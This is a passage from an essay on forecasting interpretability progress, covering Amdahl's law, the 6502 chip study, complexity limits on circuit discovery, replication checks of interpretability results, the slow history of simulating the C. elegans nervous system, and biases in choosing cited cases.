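Assuming the field stays at 300 people is also unrealistic over such long periods. If it grew by 50% a year, it would accumulate 20,000 researcher-years in eight to nine years instead of 67, and by then it would have nearly 8,000 people.

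## Do cheaper experiments shorten the work in proportion?

Testing how one neuron affects another takes seconds or minutes in a worm and milliseconds in a network. But researchers also spend time choosing what to test and working out what the results mean, and faster experiments don't shorten that part. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the same point in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, Amdahl's law gives

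speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

However large *k* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*s*. Suppose experiments filled 70% of a ten-year project, so that *s* is 0.3. If they ran ten times faster, the project would take 3.7 years. If they ran a million times faster, it would still take three years, a speed-up of 3.3, so nearly all the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed.

Nobody has measured *s* for biology. Haspel and colleagues list eight tasks, of which AI researchers could skip six. Treating the tasks as equal gives a crude estimate of one quarter for *s*, which limits the speed-up to fourfold. A hundredfold speed-up would require *s* to be 1% or less.

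The answer also depends on whether "experiment" means only the recording or includes the work around it. Randi and colleagues recorded their worms for at most 75 hours. If the atlas took 20 researcher-years, or 40,000 hours, recording was about 0.2% of the labour, and making it instant would have saved almost nothing. Studying an artificial network instead of an animal mostly saves the other work, such as breeding the animals and building the instrument.

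Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same way. Cheaper experiments might shorten the work more than the law predicts if researchers can test every possibility instead of thinking hard about which one to try. They might also shorten it less, if no number of experiments can finish what remains.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience's methods to the MOS 6502, a chip on which experiments took almost no effort. This 1970s processor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a close variant ran Atari's game console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. A simulation built from that map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, without noise.

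Engineers also know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts, such as registers that hold numbers and a unit that adds them. That unit is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods for analysing brains would lead to anything like this description.

For "behaviours" they used three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only each game's start-up. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture, for a total of 10,530 tests.

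| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors do simple jobs such as helping to add two numbers. A game fails if it needs that job while starting up, and the result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game.

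Their other analyses had similar problems:

| Method | What it found | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | None of the five examples is directly related to it |
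| Measuring correlations between pairs | Most pairs look nearly independent | Larger groups are strongly coordinated |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | The influence runs both ways |
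| Compressing all the activity into six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip processes instructions |

Some of these findings are true, but a reader could not learn from them that the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions. Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain with the methods they tried. They think it would have helped to have control over the exact code the chip was running, better methods for finding layers of organisation, and better theories. For example, they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

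### Was the test fair?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas first presented the work, some in the audience had thought of doing the same experiment, and others said it attacked a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains are variable, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn, while a chip runs whatever software someone loads onto it.

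Several of these differences should have made the chip easier to study, because it is small, does the same thing every time, and has one kind of part. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agreed that current methods might never explain how a brain computes.

A better objection is that engineers deliberately keep the layers of a computer, from transistors to software, independent of each other. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, points out that someone can design a transistor without knowing anything about video games, so there is little reason to expect any transistor to correspond to something in a game. Learning in a brain and training in a network, by contrast, adjust the connections to improve behaviour, so internal parts end up tracking things in the outside world. This would explain why similar methods have found "Texas"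 features in language models and nothing comparable in the chip.

The objection seems right, so the chip study probably understates what easy experiments can find in a network. But finding a part that tracks Texas still leaves much of the computation unexplained, and the essay concedes that nobody understands brains or language models as fully as an engine.

Jonas and Kording also limited themselves to three complicated behaviours. Interpretability researchers can write a prompt that isolates one step, such as inferring that Dallas is in Texas, and then vary a single word. This is close to the control over the code that Jonas and Kording wanted.

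Two later studies tried to learn more by intervening more. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a very small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. When they silenced its neurons one at a time, neuron 0 seemed hardly to matter. Yet cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. They then disabled many different combinations of neurons and averaged the difference each neuron made, and neuron 0 ranked as the most influential.

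So the one-at-a-time method was part of the problem, and more interventions helped. But each extra part doubles the number of combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to test a sample of them even for this tiny network.

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) returned to the chip, disturbed its transistors one by one at hundreds of different moments, and recorded which others changed immediately afterwards. They trained a neural network on half of the chip to identify those causal links from undisturbed recordings alone, and tested it on the other half. The network did significantly better than Granger causality and the other standard methods they tried.

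The trained method beat ones that experts had designed, so it is a good example of interventions that are easy to run replacing human ingenuity. However, it finds which transistor affects which, and a complete list of those links would still not describe registers or adders. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes the related point that the chip study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs.

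### Circuit questions that may be too hard for any method

The second half of the worry about Amdahl's law is that some of the work may be impossible to finish. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied a mathematical version of this problem in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, testing the common belief that complete access to a network makes it easy to reverse engineer. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form part of most language models.

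Their basic question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. A stricter version requires the circuit to match on every possible input. Both questions are NP-hard, which means any fast method that always answered them would also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

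One of their proofs uses a problem about groups of acquaintances:

1. Take a crowd of people, and draw a line between any two who know each other. Finding *k* people who all know one another is one of the famous hard problems.
2. Build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each line, and two more for the input and output.
3. Set the connection strengths so that a circuit of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2 neurons works exactly when *k* people all know one another. For ten people, that is 10 + 45 + 2 = 57 neurons.
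4. Anyone who could always quickly tell whether such a circuit exists could therefore also quickly find out whether the crowd contains such a group.

A year later, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many more questions, including a version of activation patching. The results for known inputs include:

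| Question about a network | Is there a fast method that always works? |
|---|---|
| Which small set of neurons gives the right output on its own? | Almost certainly not |
| Which small set changes the output when removed? | Almost certainly not |
| Which small set, when patched, produces the output of another run? | Almost certainly not |
| Which small set includes at least one neuron from every working circuit? | Almost certainly not |
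| Which neurons respond to one group of inputs and not to another? | Yes |
| What is one working circuit, of any size, and one neuron it cannot lose? | Yes |

For the four hard questions, keeping the network shallow doesn't help. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much either. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation, such as always coming within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or being right with high probability, and ruled out fast methods for all five. (These proofs rest on standard but unproven assumptions, and they leave open whether a fast method could always come within some fixed multiple, such as twice the smallest size.)

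If the only way to answer a question is to try every combination of neurons, higher throughput hardly helps. Each added neuron doubles the number of combinations, so a millionfold increase in throughput is enough to cover only about 20 more neurons (2²⁰ is about a million).

But the proofs concern the worst case. The network in the acquaintance proof was never trained, and mathematicians chose its connection strengths to make the problem hard. Trained networks may have a structure that makes their circuits easy to find, as Adolfi and colleagues accept. They studied the worst case because little is known about that structure, and they think the evidence so far is discouraging, since current methods often identify different circuits. That evidence is weak, because the same thing would happen if a network had several working circuits for the same task.

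Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit. An explanation with 60 neurons instead of 57 is nearly as good. The last row of the table shows that a fast method can always find some working circuit, though possibly a very large one. Some of the hard questions translate into a standard logic problem that existing software can often solve in practice.

The versions of the problem that cover every possible input are more worrying, because the prompts that nobody tested may be the ones that matter for safety. A circuit can match the model on a million test prompts and still fail on the next one. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a working circuit is even harder when it must work on every input. Cheaper experiments let researchers test many more prompts, but not all of them.

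### The case for gains in proportion

A count of experiments per year leaves out some advantages of experimenting on networks. Biologists repeat measurements because cells and animals vary, and halving the random error by averaging takes four times as many repeats. A patch on a given prompt needs no repeats. Researchers can also compare a model with a copy that differs in only one value, which is a closer match than any two worms.

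Faster tests also let researchers reject wrong ideas sooner. Suppose a biologist and an interpretability researcher each need one week to think of a hypothesis, but the biologist needs 25 weeks to test it and the interpretability researcher can run a patching test in one day. The cycle drops from 26 weeks to 1.2, so the interpretability researcher can reject bad ideas about 22 times faster. If each idea instead takes 12 weeks to think of, the cycle drops from 37 weeks to 12.2, and the gain is only threefold. Fast testing therefore helps most where ideas are plentiful and most of them are wrong, which fairly describes a young field.

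Exact measurements can still mislead. Hu and colleagues note that the result of activation patching can depend on how researchers alter the prompt and which score they use. Rerunning the same patch a thousand times will repeat any error those choices cause.

### Did cheap checks correct published results?

If cheap experiments correct mistakes quickly, interpretability's published errors should not last long. The record from 2026 is mixed.

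One example is the sparse autoencoder, the tool that produced the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is a second network that learns to express a model's internal values as a sum of a few features from a long list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions partly fixed at random values. If the standard tests detect real features, the ordinary versions should score much higher on them.

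The fully trained versions scored slightly higher than the partly random ones on two measures and slightly lower on a third. They scored 0.90 against 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, 0.72 against 0.69 for how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.72 against 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the designs reproduced the data fairly well but found only 7–9% of the features.

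This shows that good scores on the standard tests are not enough to establish that features are real. It doesn't show that the features in Claude 3 Sonnet are meaningless. In one of the partly random versions, each feature could still turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction, so some learning was possible.

Each training run took about 12 hours on one processor and cost roughly $24 at $2 an hour, so a hundred runs would have cost only $2,400. Yet this check came more than two years after researchers began using sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023. Price can't explain that delay; someone had to think of the comparison and consider it worth making.

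A second case ended less clearly. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. When they injected a different word there, the next line ended in that word in 70% of 25 poems.

Jacopin (2026, *Planning or Improvisation?*) looked for the same thing in four much smaller open models, using one consumer graphics card. In seven combinations of model and feature-finding tool, the intervention worked at only one place in the poem, as in Claude, but that place was right before the rhyme rather than at the line break. Injecting a word at the line break usually made it the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin then replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with values from a poem with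 a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original result applies, not a refutation. That is sensible, because Hanna and Ameisen have reported rhyme planning in open Qwen3 models and argue that it appears as models get larger. Jacopin also had to find features by a different method, since the original tool wasn't available for these models. Although the experiments were cheap, outsiders couldn't run the one that would have settled the question, a test on Claude, because its parameters are private.

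Quick checks work better when researchers run them on their own results before publishing. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026), a study of the language model Mamba-2, repeated 102 experimental conditions on a second collection of text. One finding, which accounted for 32 of the 102, applied only to the first collection, and the paper reported that limit. Such checks don't seem to be the norm. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), most circuit studies examine a single model, and often just one saved version of it.

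AI agents could take over much of the rerunning. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an AI system that repeats interpretability studies and checks their conclusions. In one study, it found that a circuit described as strongly supported had a measured performance of −4.2%. In another, removing the supposedly important circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts. In both studies, the original results already contradicted the conclusion, so the mistake was in interpreting them.

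Agents have trouble with that step too. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), the best system succeeded on about half of its tasks, and agents still had difficulty judging whether existing results supported a claim. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent's explanations with human ones for six published circuit analyses, and warns that apparent agreement can hide deeper problems with the evaluation. There is often no known right answer to check either explanation against.

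### Which parts of the work speed up

Higher throughput speeds up work that consists of going through a list with a clear score for each item, such as testing every neuron, repeating a result on new prompts, running random controls, or rejecting a hypothesis that makes a definite prediction. It helps much less with testing combinations of parts, and only indirectly with deciding what kind of part to look for, thinking of the control that would expose a mistake, and judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

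Interpretability has also had most of this advantage from the start. Running one processor all year for each of 200 researchers would cost at most 7% of the field's yearly spending. If cost is a fair guide to the share of the work, making all the patches run on those processors free would speed up research by no more than about 8%. The gain could be larger for frontier models, where a single experiment can still cost thousands of dollars. But for small models, the field's progress already reflects nearly free experiments, so a forecast based on that progress should not be shortened again to account for fast patching.

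## Why is there still no working simulation of the worm's nervous system?

Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, and computers have been powerful enough to simulate 302 neurons for at least as long. Forty years later, nobody has a working simulation of the whole nervous system. The delay could mean that even a tiny nervous system is extremely hard to understand, that hardly anyone tried, or that the necessary instruments didn't exist.

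People disagree about what "working" should mean. No model yet meets the fairly strict standard that a researcher trying to build such a simulation proposed in the magazine Asterisk in 2025. Under that standard, a simulated worm in a simulated dish should behave like a real worm, respond the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and keep doing so without its errors building up.

### The attempts

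Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a physical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. In the late 1990s, a team at the University of Oregon and another in Japan planned models based on the wiring map, but according to Asterisk, neither project really got started.

A team at Hiroshima University got further in about 2004 with Virtual C. elegans, which simulated the circuits for movement and responded to virtual pokes on the head. The team knew which neurons connect but not how strongly, so it used machine learning to search for values that made the simulated worm react as a real one would. The match showed that some set of values can produce these reactions, but not that real worms use it.

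Jeff Kaufman's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2011) listed everyone who seemed to have worked on the problem, which came to 16 people at seven institutions, with papers from 1997 to 2005. If each worked on it full time for two years, which is a guess, the total is 32 researcher-years, within the range for tracing the wiring map itself (20 to 75). A commenter pointed out that the list omitted work at Tulsa and Leeds on the worm's movement.

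The commenter was Stephen Larson, who was coordinating OpenWorm, then a new project. It began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Larson, then a graduate student in San Diego, saw the tweet. By early 2011 they had a team of academics at several institutions. The team simulated a soft body with muscles, modeled all 302 neurons, and released everything as free software.

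Kaufman's *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) disputes news stories from that year announcing that researchers had uploaded a worm's mind into a robot. The robot's designer had apparently set every connection to either +1 or −1.

David Dalrymple began a separate project, Nemaload, at MIT in 2011. Dalrymple compared a connectome to a circuit diagram that shows the wires but not the components. The plan was to stimulate single neurons in living worms with light, thousands of times, and record how the others responded. A statistical program would choose each new experiment.

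Dalrymple later put the full budget at about $1 million. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, gave roughly $10,000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave roughly $100,000 before losing interest. Dalrymple left the project in 2012 and later wrote that $1 million in seed money would have kept it going.

A budget of $1 million probably wouldn't have been enough to finish the work. At $250,000 per researcher-year, it pays for four researcher-years, with nothing left for microscopes. The signal atlas that Randi and colleagues published in 2023 may have taken about 20 researcher-years, even with better tools, and it covered only a quarter of the pairs of neurons.

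### An optimist and a pessimist

In 2011 Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance (499 in 500) that one would exist by 1 January 2020. Most of the remaining 0.2% covered the possibility that the task was hard enough to take eight years. Commenters called this overconfident. Dalrymple agreed that it was probably the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, but didn't change the numbers.

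Kaufman's review drew the opposite conclusion. After finding only incomplete models with guesswork in the gaps, Kaufman wrote that emulating a human brain was "probably hundreds of years" away, and gave the arithmetic in a comment:

1. The worm had taken 25 years so far, and might take another 10.
2. It needed perhaps a hundredth of the discoveries that a human brain would need, so a human brain would take 100 × 35 = 3,500 years.
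3. Early successes might attract enough people to speed things up tenfold, which gives 350 years.

Kaufman gave this estimate very wide error bars. Step 3 allows for more people in future, but step 1 uses the full 25 years, although the first of the listed papers came out 11 years after the map. Someone objected that most of the work in the Human Genome Project went into developing methods, and that progress was fast after that. Kaufman answered that methods for a transparent worm with very limited learning would be only about 1% of what a human brain requires, but admitted that the evidence for this wasn't strong.

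Kaufman's ten years ran out in 2021, so even the pessimist was too hopeful about the worm.

### A review that changed its explanation

In October of that year, the pseudonymous writer niconiconi (2021) checked on both projects in *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*. Nemaload had ended. Larson had told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to its goal, and niconiconi found little sign of progress since. In the first version of the post, niconiconi repeated Kaufman's "hundreds of years" and asked what the unsolvable difficulties were.

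niconiconi then added three updates. The first gave technical reasons, mainly that nobody could read connection strengths from a living worm, along with Dalrymple's remark about the $1 million. The second passed on an account of a talk that Dalrymple gave in 2020. Someone who attended understood that the missing technology could be built, but that nobody was interested in building it. Within a week of the original post, several insiders had replied, including Dalrymple. In the third update niconiconi called the shortage of researchers and funding a main reason for the slow progress.

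In every version of the post, the worm had gone unsimulated for 35 years. The explanation shifted from the difficulty of the problem towards neglect of it, because people who had worked on it described how little work had been done. Their account needs some caution, since anyone whose project failed would rather blame the funding than the idea. But Dalrymple also admitted to having been overconfident about how easy Nemaload would be, and even more overconfident that other people would continue it.

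### Too few people

Dalrymple thought that from 2014 through 2017 there was very little work on a machine for uploading worms. Once or twice, an undergraduate on a summer internship at MIT looked into it for a month, and Dalrymple thought this made up 3–8% of the world's effort. If one month was 8%, the total was about one researcher-year. If two months were 3%, it was about five and a half researcher-years. Even the higher figure is equivalent to fewer than one and a half people working full time over the four years. The estimate rests on one person's impression and leaves out ordinary worm neuroscience, which produced many of the tools.

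Dalrymple also explained in the reply why academics stayed away. Nemaload needed simultaneous advances in genetics, optics, computer vision, anatomy, modelling and automated experiments, whereas academics advance their careers by making progress in one speciality. A half-finished system would have produced few publishable results, because biologists who want to study a particular circuit have cheaper ways to do it. The worm is also too unlike a person to attract much medical funding.

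Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation across all species, from worms to humans. They found no focused research organisation (an institute set up for one large engineering problem) devoted to the worm, although Larson had called for something similar in 2021.

OpenWorm's February 2026 roadmap lists five infrastructure tasks that have to come before most of the new modelling (OpenWorm, 2026). Together they need an estimated 133 hours, less than a month's work for one person, yet the roadmap lists the owner of each task as "TBD". Even if that estimate is too low, as software estimates often are, the lack of owners for such a small amount of work shows that the project is short of people.

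The Human Brain Project did not meet its goals despite its huge budget, which shows that money alone doesn't guarantee success. But the project was trying to simulate a brain with hundreds of millions of times as many neurons as the worm's, so its failure is poor evidence about what a well-funded worm project would achieve.

### Instruments that came late

For decades, the main way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to place an electrode on it by hand. Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once. The tools for doing better arrived over nearly twenty years:

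| Year | What became possible in the worm | Years since the wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Switching neurons on with light (optogenetics) | 19 |
| 2014 | Imaging activity across the whole brain | 28 |
| 2021 | Identifying nearly every neuron by colour (NeuroPAL) | 35 |
| 2023 | Measuring signals between thousands of pairs of neurons | 37 |

Better proteins for making active neurons glow, and microscopes fast enough to record the glow, also appeared between 2013 and 2015. Nemaload began before any of these tools except optogenetics. A well-funded team in 2011 would have had to invent much of its own equipment.

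Counted from 2021, when the main tools were all available, the problem has been open for five years, rather than the forty Kaufman started with. However, neglect may have caused some of the wait for those tools. The colour code was made specifically for worms, and a larger field of worm research might have produced it sooner. More worm researchers would probably have made less difference to the glowing proteins, which a large laboratory developed for neuroscience in general.

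Haspel and colleagues combine the two explanations. They call OpenWorm "a massive step in the right direction" but think it lacked experiments designed to supply a simulation with data, and conclude that "data was the limiting factor all along". OpenWorm had to rely on data biologists had published for other purposes. Nobody could infer the settings of the worm's neurons from its behaviour either, because many different settings would produce the same movements.

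They were proposing to collect the missing data, so they had a reason to see data as the problem, but other evidence supports them. For *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* (2025), Simeon, Kashyap and colleagues had to convert recordings from 12 experiments into a common format before anyone could analyse them together. The Transmitter's 2025 essay *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* adds that the existing datasets are too small for a model of the whole worm, and that the data on wiring, molecules and activity come from different animals.

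### How hard is the worm itself?

There are also real scientific obstacles, which more people and better microscopes would not automatically remove.

A wiring map leaves out the strength and timing of the connections, so nobody could use one to work out the dynamics of "even two neurons", as the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder put it in a passage that Haspel and colleagues quote. Connection strengths also change as a worm learns, for example, that a certain temperature means food. The simulations that Kaufman reviewed in 2014 had fixed strengths and could not learn anything.

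Many of the signals that bypass synapses are neuropeptides, small proteins that drift from a neuron to other cells and change how those cells respond. OpenWorm's roadmap lists 31,479 neuropeptide interactions to add to its model, compared with about 5,000 chemical synapses in the 1986 map. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included neuropeptides, and the model in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still omits signalling outside synapses.

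Finally, as many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can vary between two worms of the same age and sex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may therefore not match any real worm. Averaging doesn't necessarily help, because two sets of values can each work in a model while their average may not.

These obstacles are serious for anyone who starts from the wiring map, but they matter less to someone who stimulates each neuron and measures the response, because the response reflects the strength of the connection and any neuropeptides that act quickly enough. Variation between worms can also be measured, by testing many of them. It may matter less than the 40–50% figure suggests, because worms with different synapses still crawl, feed and lay eggs in much the same way.

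Learning remains difficult to simulate, and so do the effects of combined inputs. The signal atlas gives only the average effect of one neuron on another. Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their minimum standard for success because it takes longer than the recordings they plan. A simulation could therefore meet their standard without being able to learn, as every living worm can.

### The position in late 2026

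Some partial models now do fairly well. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and a body that senses its surroundings and zigzags towards food. Its builders checked single-neuron models against electrode recordings for only five neurons and set the parameters of the rest by grouping similar cells. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers a smaller set of neurons involved in movement. It compares the effects of stimulating each simulated neuron with those measured in real worms, which is a better test than checking whether the model crawls.

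OpenWorm's roadmap describes a working simulation of the worm's body, muscles and 302 neurons, but the neurons are all identical and get no feedback from the body. The project set targets of September 2026 for replacing them with 128 different types and December for making the simulated worm respond to touch. It also plans to compare its simulated signals with the measured atlas and require a correlation of at least 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 would account for about a quarter of the variation in the measurements, so it is a useful checkpoint, but the simulation would still be far from complete.

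Public attention has moved to the fruit fly. In September 2026, people online used the new male fly connectome to make virtual flies that seemed to play video games and trade cryptocurrency. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained heavily on one piece of music and hardly used what it saw.

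Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the same problem deliberately absurd. They connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body:

1. They fed signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random.
2. They left the worm's connections as they were.
3. They trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs.

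The result walked very much like a real fly. All the learning had happened in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm's. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, tried a similar replacement on benchmark tasks. Randomised networks often did better than the real wiring, though worms did not evolve to do these tasks.

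### What would settle it?

Lifelike movement doesn't show which explanation is right, since a network with a worm's wiring can apparently be made to walk like a fly. A better test is whether a simulation predicts the effects of interventions that weren't used to build it. The Transmitter suggests disabling an ion channel (a pore that lets charge into a neuron) or stimulating a neuron in both the simulation and a living worm, then comparing the results. The simulation should also predict these results better than one with scrambled wiring.

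Kaufman's 2014 post proposes a harder test. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scan them, and check whether a simulation built from each worm's scan responds the way that worm was trained to. Passing would require measuring the connection strengths in individual worms, which nobody can yet do.

Measuring how prediction error falls as data accumulate would help show whether the obstacle is missing data or intrinsic difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models, trained on recordings from 284 worms, that predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. In the type of model that improved most steadily, each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. They estimate that predicting about two minutes ahead would take roughly 8,400 worms, which is nearly five doublings, so the error should fall to about a ninth. The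 rig that Haspel and colleagues propose could process that many worms in two months.

If the error falls ninefold and predictions of interventions also improve, then missing data explain most of the delay. If the error levels off after one or two doublings, the recordings probably lack something important, such as slow neuropeptide signals or differences between animals, and the pessimists will have a much stronger case.

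Whether neglect or missing instruments caused the delay depends on what a successful team turns out to need. If a few dozen people succeed with tools that existed by 2023, the delay since then was mostly due to neglect, though missing instruments still explain much of the delay before it. If the team first has to invent a new sensor, such as one that tracks voltage in every neuron at once, then the instruments were still missing in 2026. Nobody has yet collected a dataset of this size, so the forty years so far are weak evidence of how long a properly staffed attempt would take.

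## How does the choice of cited cases bias the estimate?

Biologists worked out the genetic code within 13 years of discovering the double helix, whereas neuroscientists were still arguing about how certain cells in the retina detect the direction of movement half a century after finding those cells. Both facts are accurate, but a forecaster who cites the first will estimate a much shorter timescale for interpretability than one who cites the second. The choice of cases usually biases the estimate in one of four ways: citing only solved problems, citing only famous failures, studying what is easy to study, or setting the start and end dates once the outcome is known.

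### Leaving out the problems that are still open

Suppose researchers start on ten problems at the same time. Thirty years later they have solved four, after 5, 8, 12 and 20 years, and six are still open. The solved problems took 11.25 years on average, so a forecaster who looks up only solved problems will expect a solution to take about 11 years. But the median time to a solution for all ten problems is more than 30 years, because fewer than half have been solved.

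The six open problems are censored cases. All the data show about their solution times is that they exceed 30 years. Leaving them out makes the average too short, and so does pretending that someone solved them at 30, which gives 22.5 years. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics best known from medical trials in which some patients are still alive at the end, counts each open case for exactly as long as it has lasted. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works like this:

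share still open at time *t* = product, over every solution time up to *t*, of (1 − problems solved then ÷ problems under observation just before)

When all six open problems are 30 years old, the formula simply gives 60% still open. It is more useful when their ages differ. Suppose three of the six are only 6, 10 and 15 years old:

| Years since the start | Problems under observation | Solved | Share still open |
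|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 79% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 66% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 49% |

The ten-year-old problem counts in the first two rows and then drops out, because nobody knows whether it will still be open at 12 years. The median is now 20 years. The sample still has six open problems, but three of them are too young to provide much information.

A cruder method divides the number of solutions by the total years of waiting. In the original example that is 4 ÷ (45 + 180), or 1.8% a year, which gives a half-life of 39 years. This method can extrapolate beyond the 30 years of data, but only by assuming that the rate never changes.

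Both methods also assume that the problems that drop out are no harder than the ones that remain. If people stop listing problems that look hopeless, the estimate will still be too short.

### Citing the famous failures

Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. *The limited upside of interpretability* cites the Human Brain Project as a warning, and notes that almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it a year after it began. The dispute was partly about a management change that sidelined cognitive scientists. The project is famous for its size and this dispute as well as for its failure. Small projects that run out of money, like Nemaload, are rarely cited as warnings. If the most ambitious projects are more likely both to fail and to be remembered, a forecast based on remembered failures will be too pessimistic.

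Accounts of interpretability's own record have the same problem. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott reviewed five lines of work in AI Frontiers, all of them disappointments. One was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the model's output. The maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A month earlier, Amodei had told the field's history mostly through its successes, from car detectors in image networks to traced circuits in Claude. Both accounts can be accurate, but neither gives a success rate because neither includes the total number of projects there were to choose from.

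### Studying what is easy to study

Even a complete list of solved problems reflects what researchers chose to work on. The best evidence comes from human genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers exist on each gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological features. Just 15 features predicted this nearly as well as all 430, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would be a perfect ordering). The 15 included how much RNA the gene produces in various tissues, how long the gene is and how well people tolerate mutations in it. Many of these features affected how easily biologists could study a gene with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s.

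Genes that were studied early continued to get more attention. The 16% of genes that had appeared in the literature by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, about five times as much per gene as the rest. Overall, 5% of genes accounted for half of all publications. Important genes got more attention, but Stoeger and colleagues found that attention varied much more than importance. Using a straight-line forecast, they estimated that biologists would need at least five more decades to study every gene sufficiently, but the same kind of forecast failed badly for sequencing in 1998.

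The imbalance has barely changed since. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every protein gets equal attention and 1 if a single protein gets all of it. The coefficient fell from 0.87 in 2013 to 0.85 in 2022.

Scientists can cheaply test thousands of genes at once, but Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) found in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* that they drop the unfamiliar genes when they write up their results. In 15 genome-wide studies, disabling a gene had a measurable effect for 9,268 genes, but the studies' titles and abstracts named only 18 of them, mostly well-known ones. Papers on less popular genes tend to collect more citations, so fear of being ignored doesn't justify leaving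 them out.

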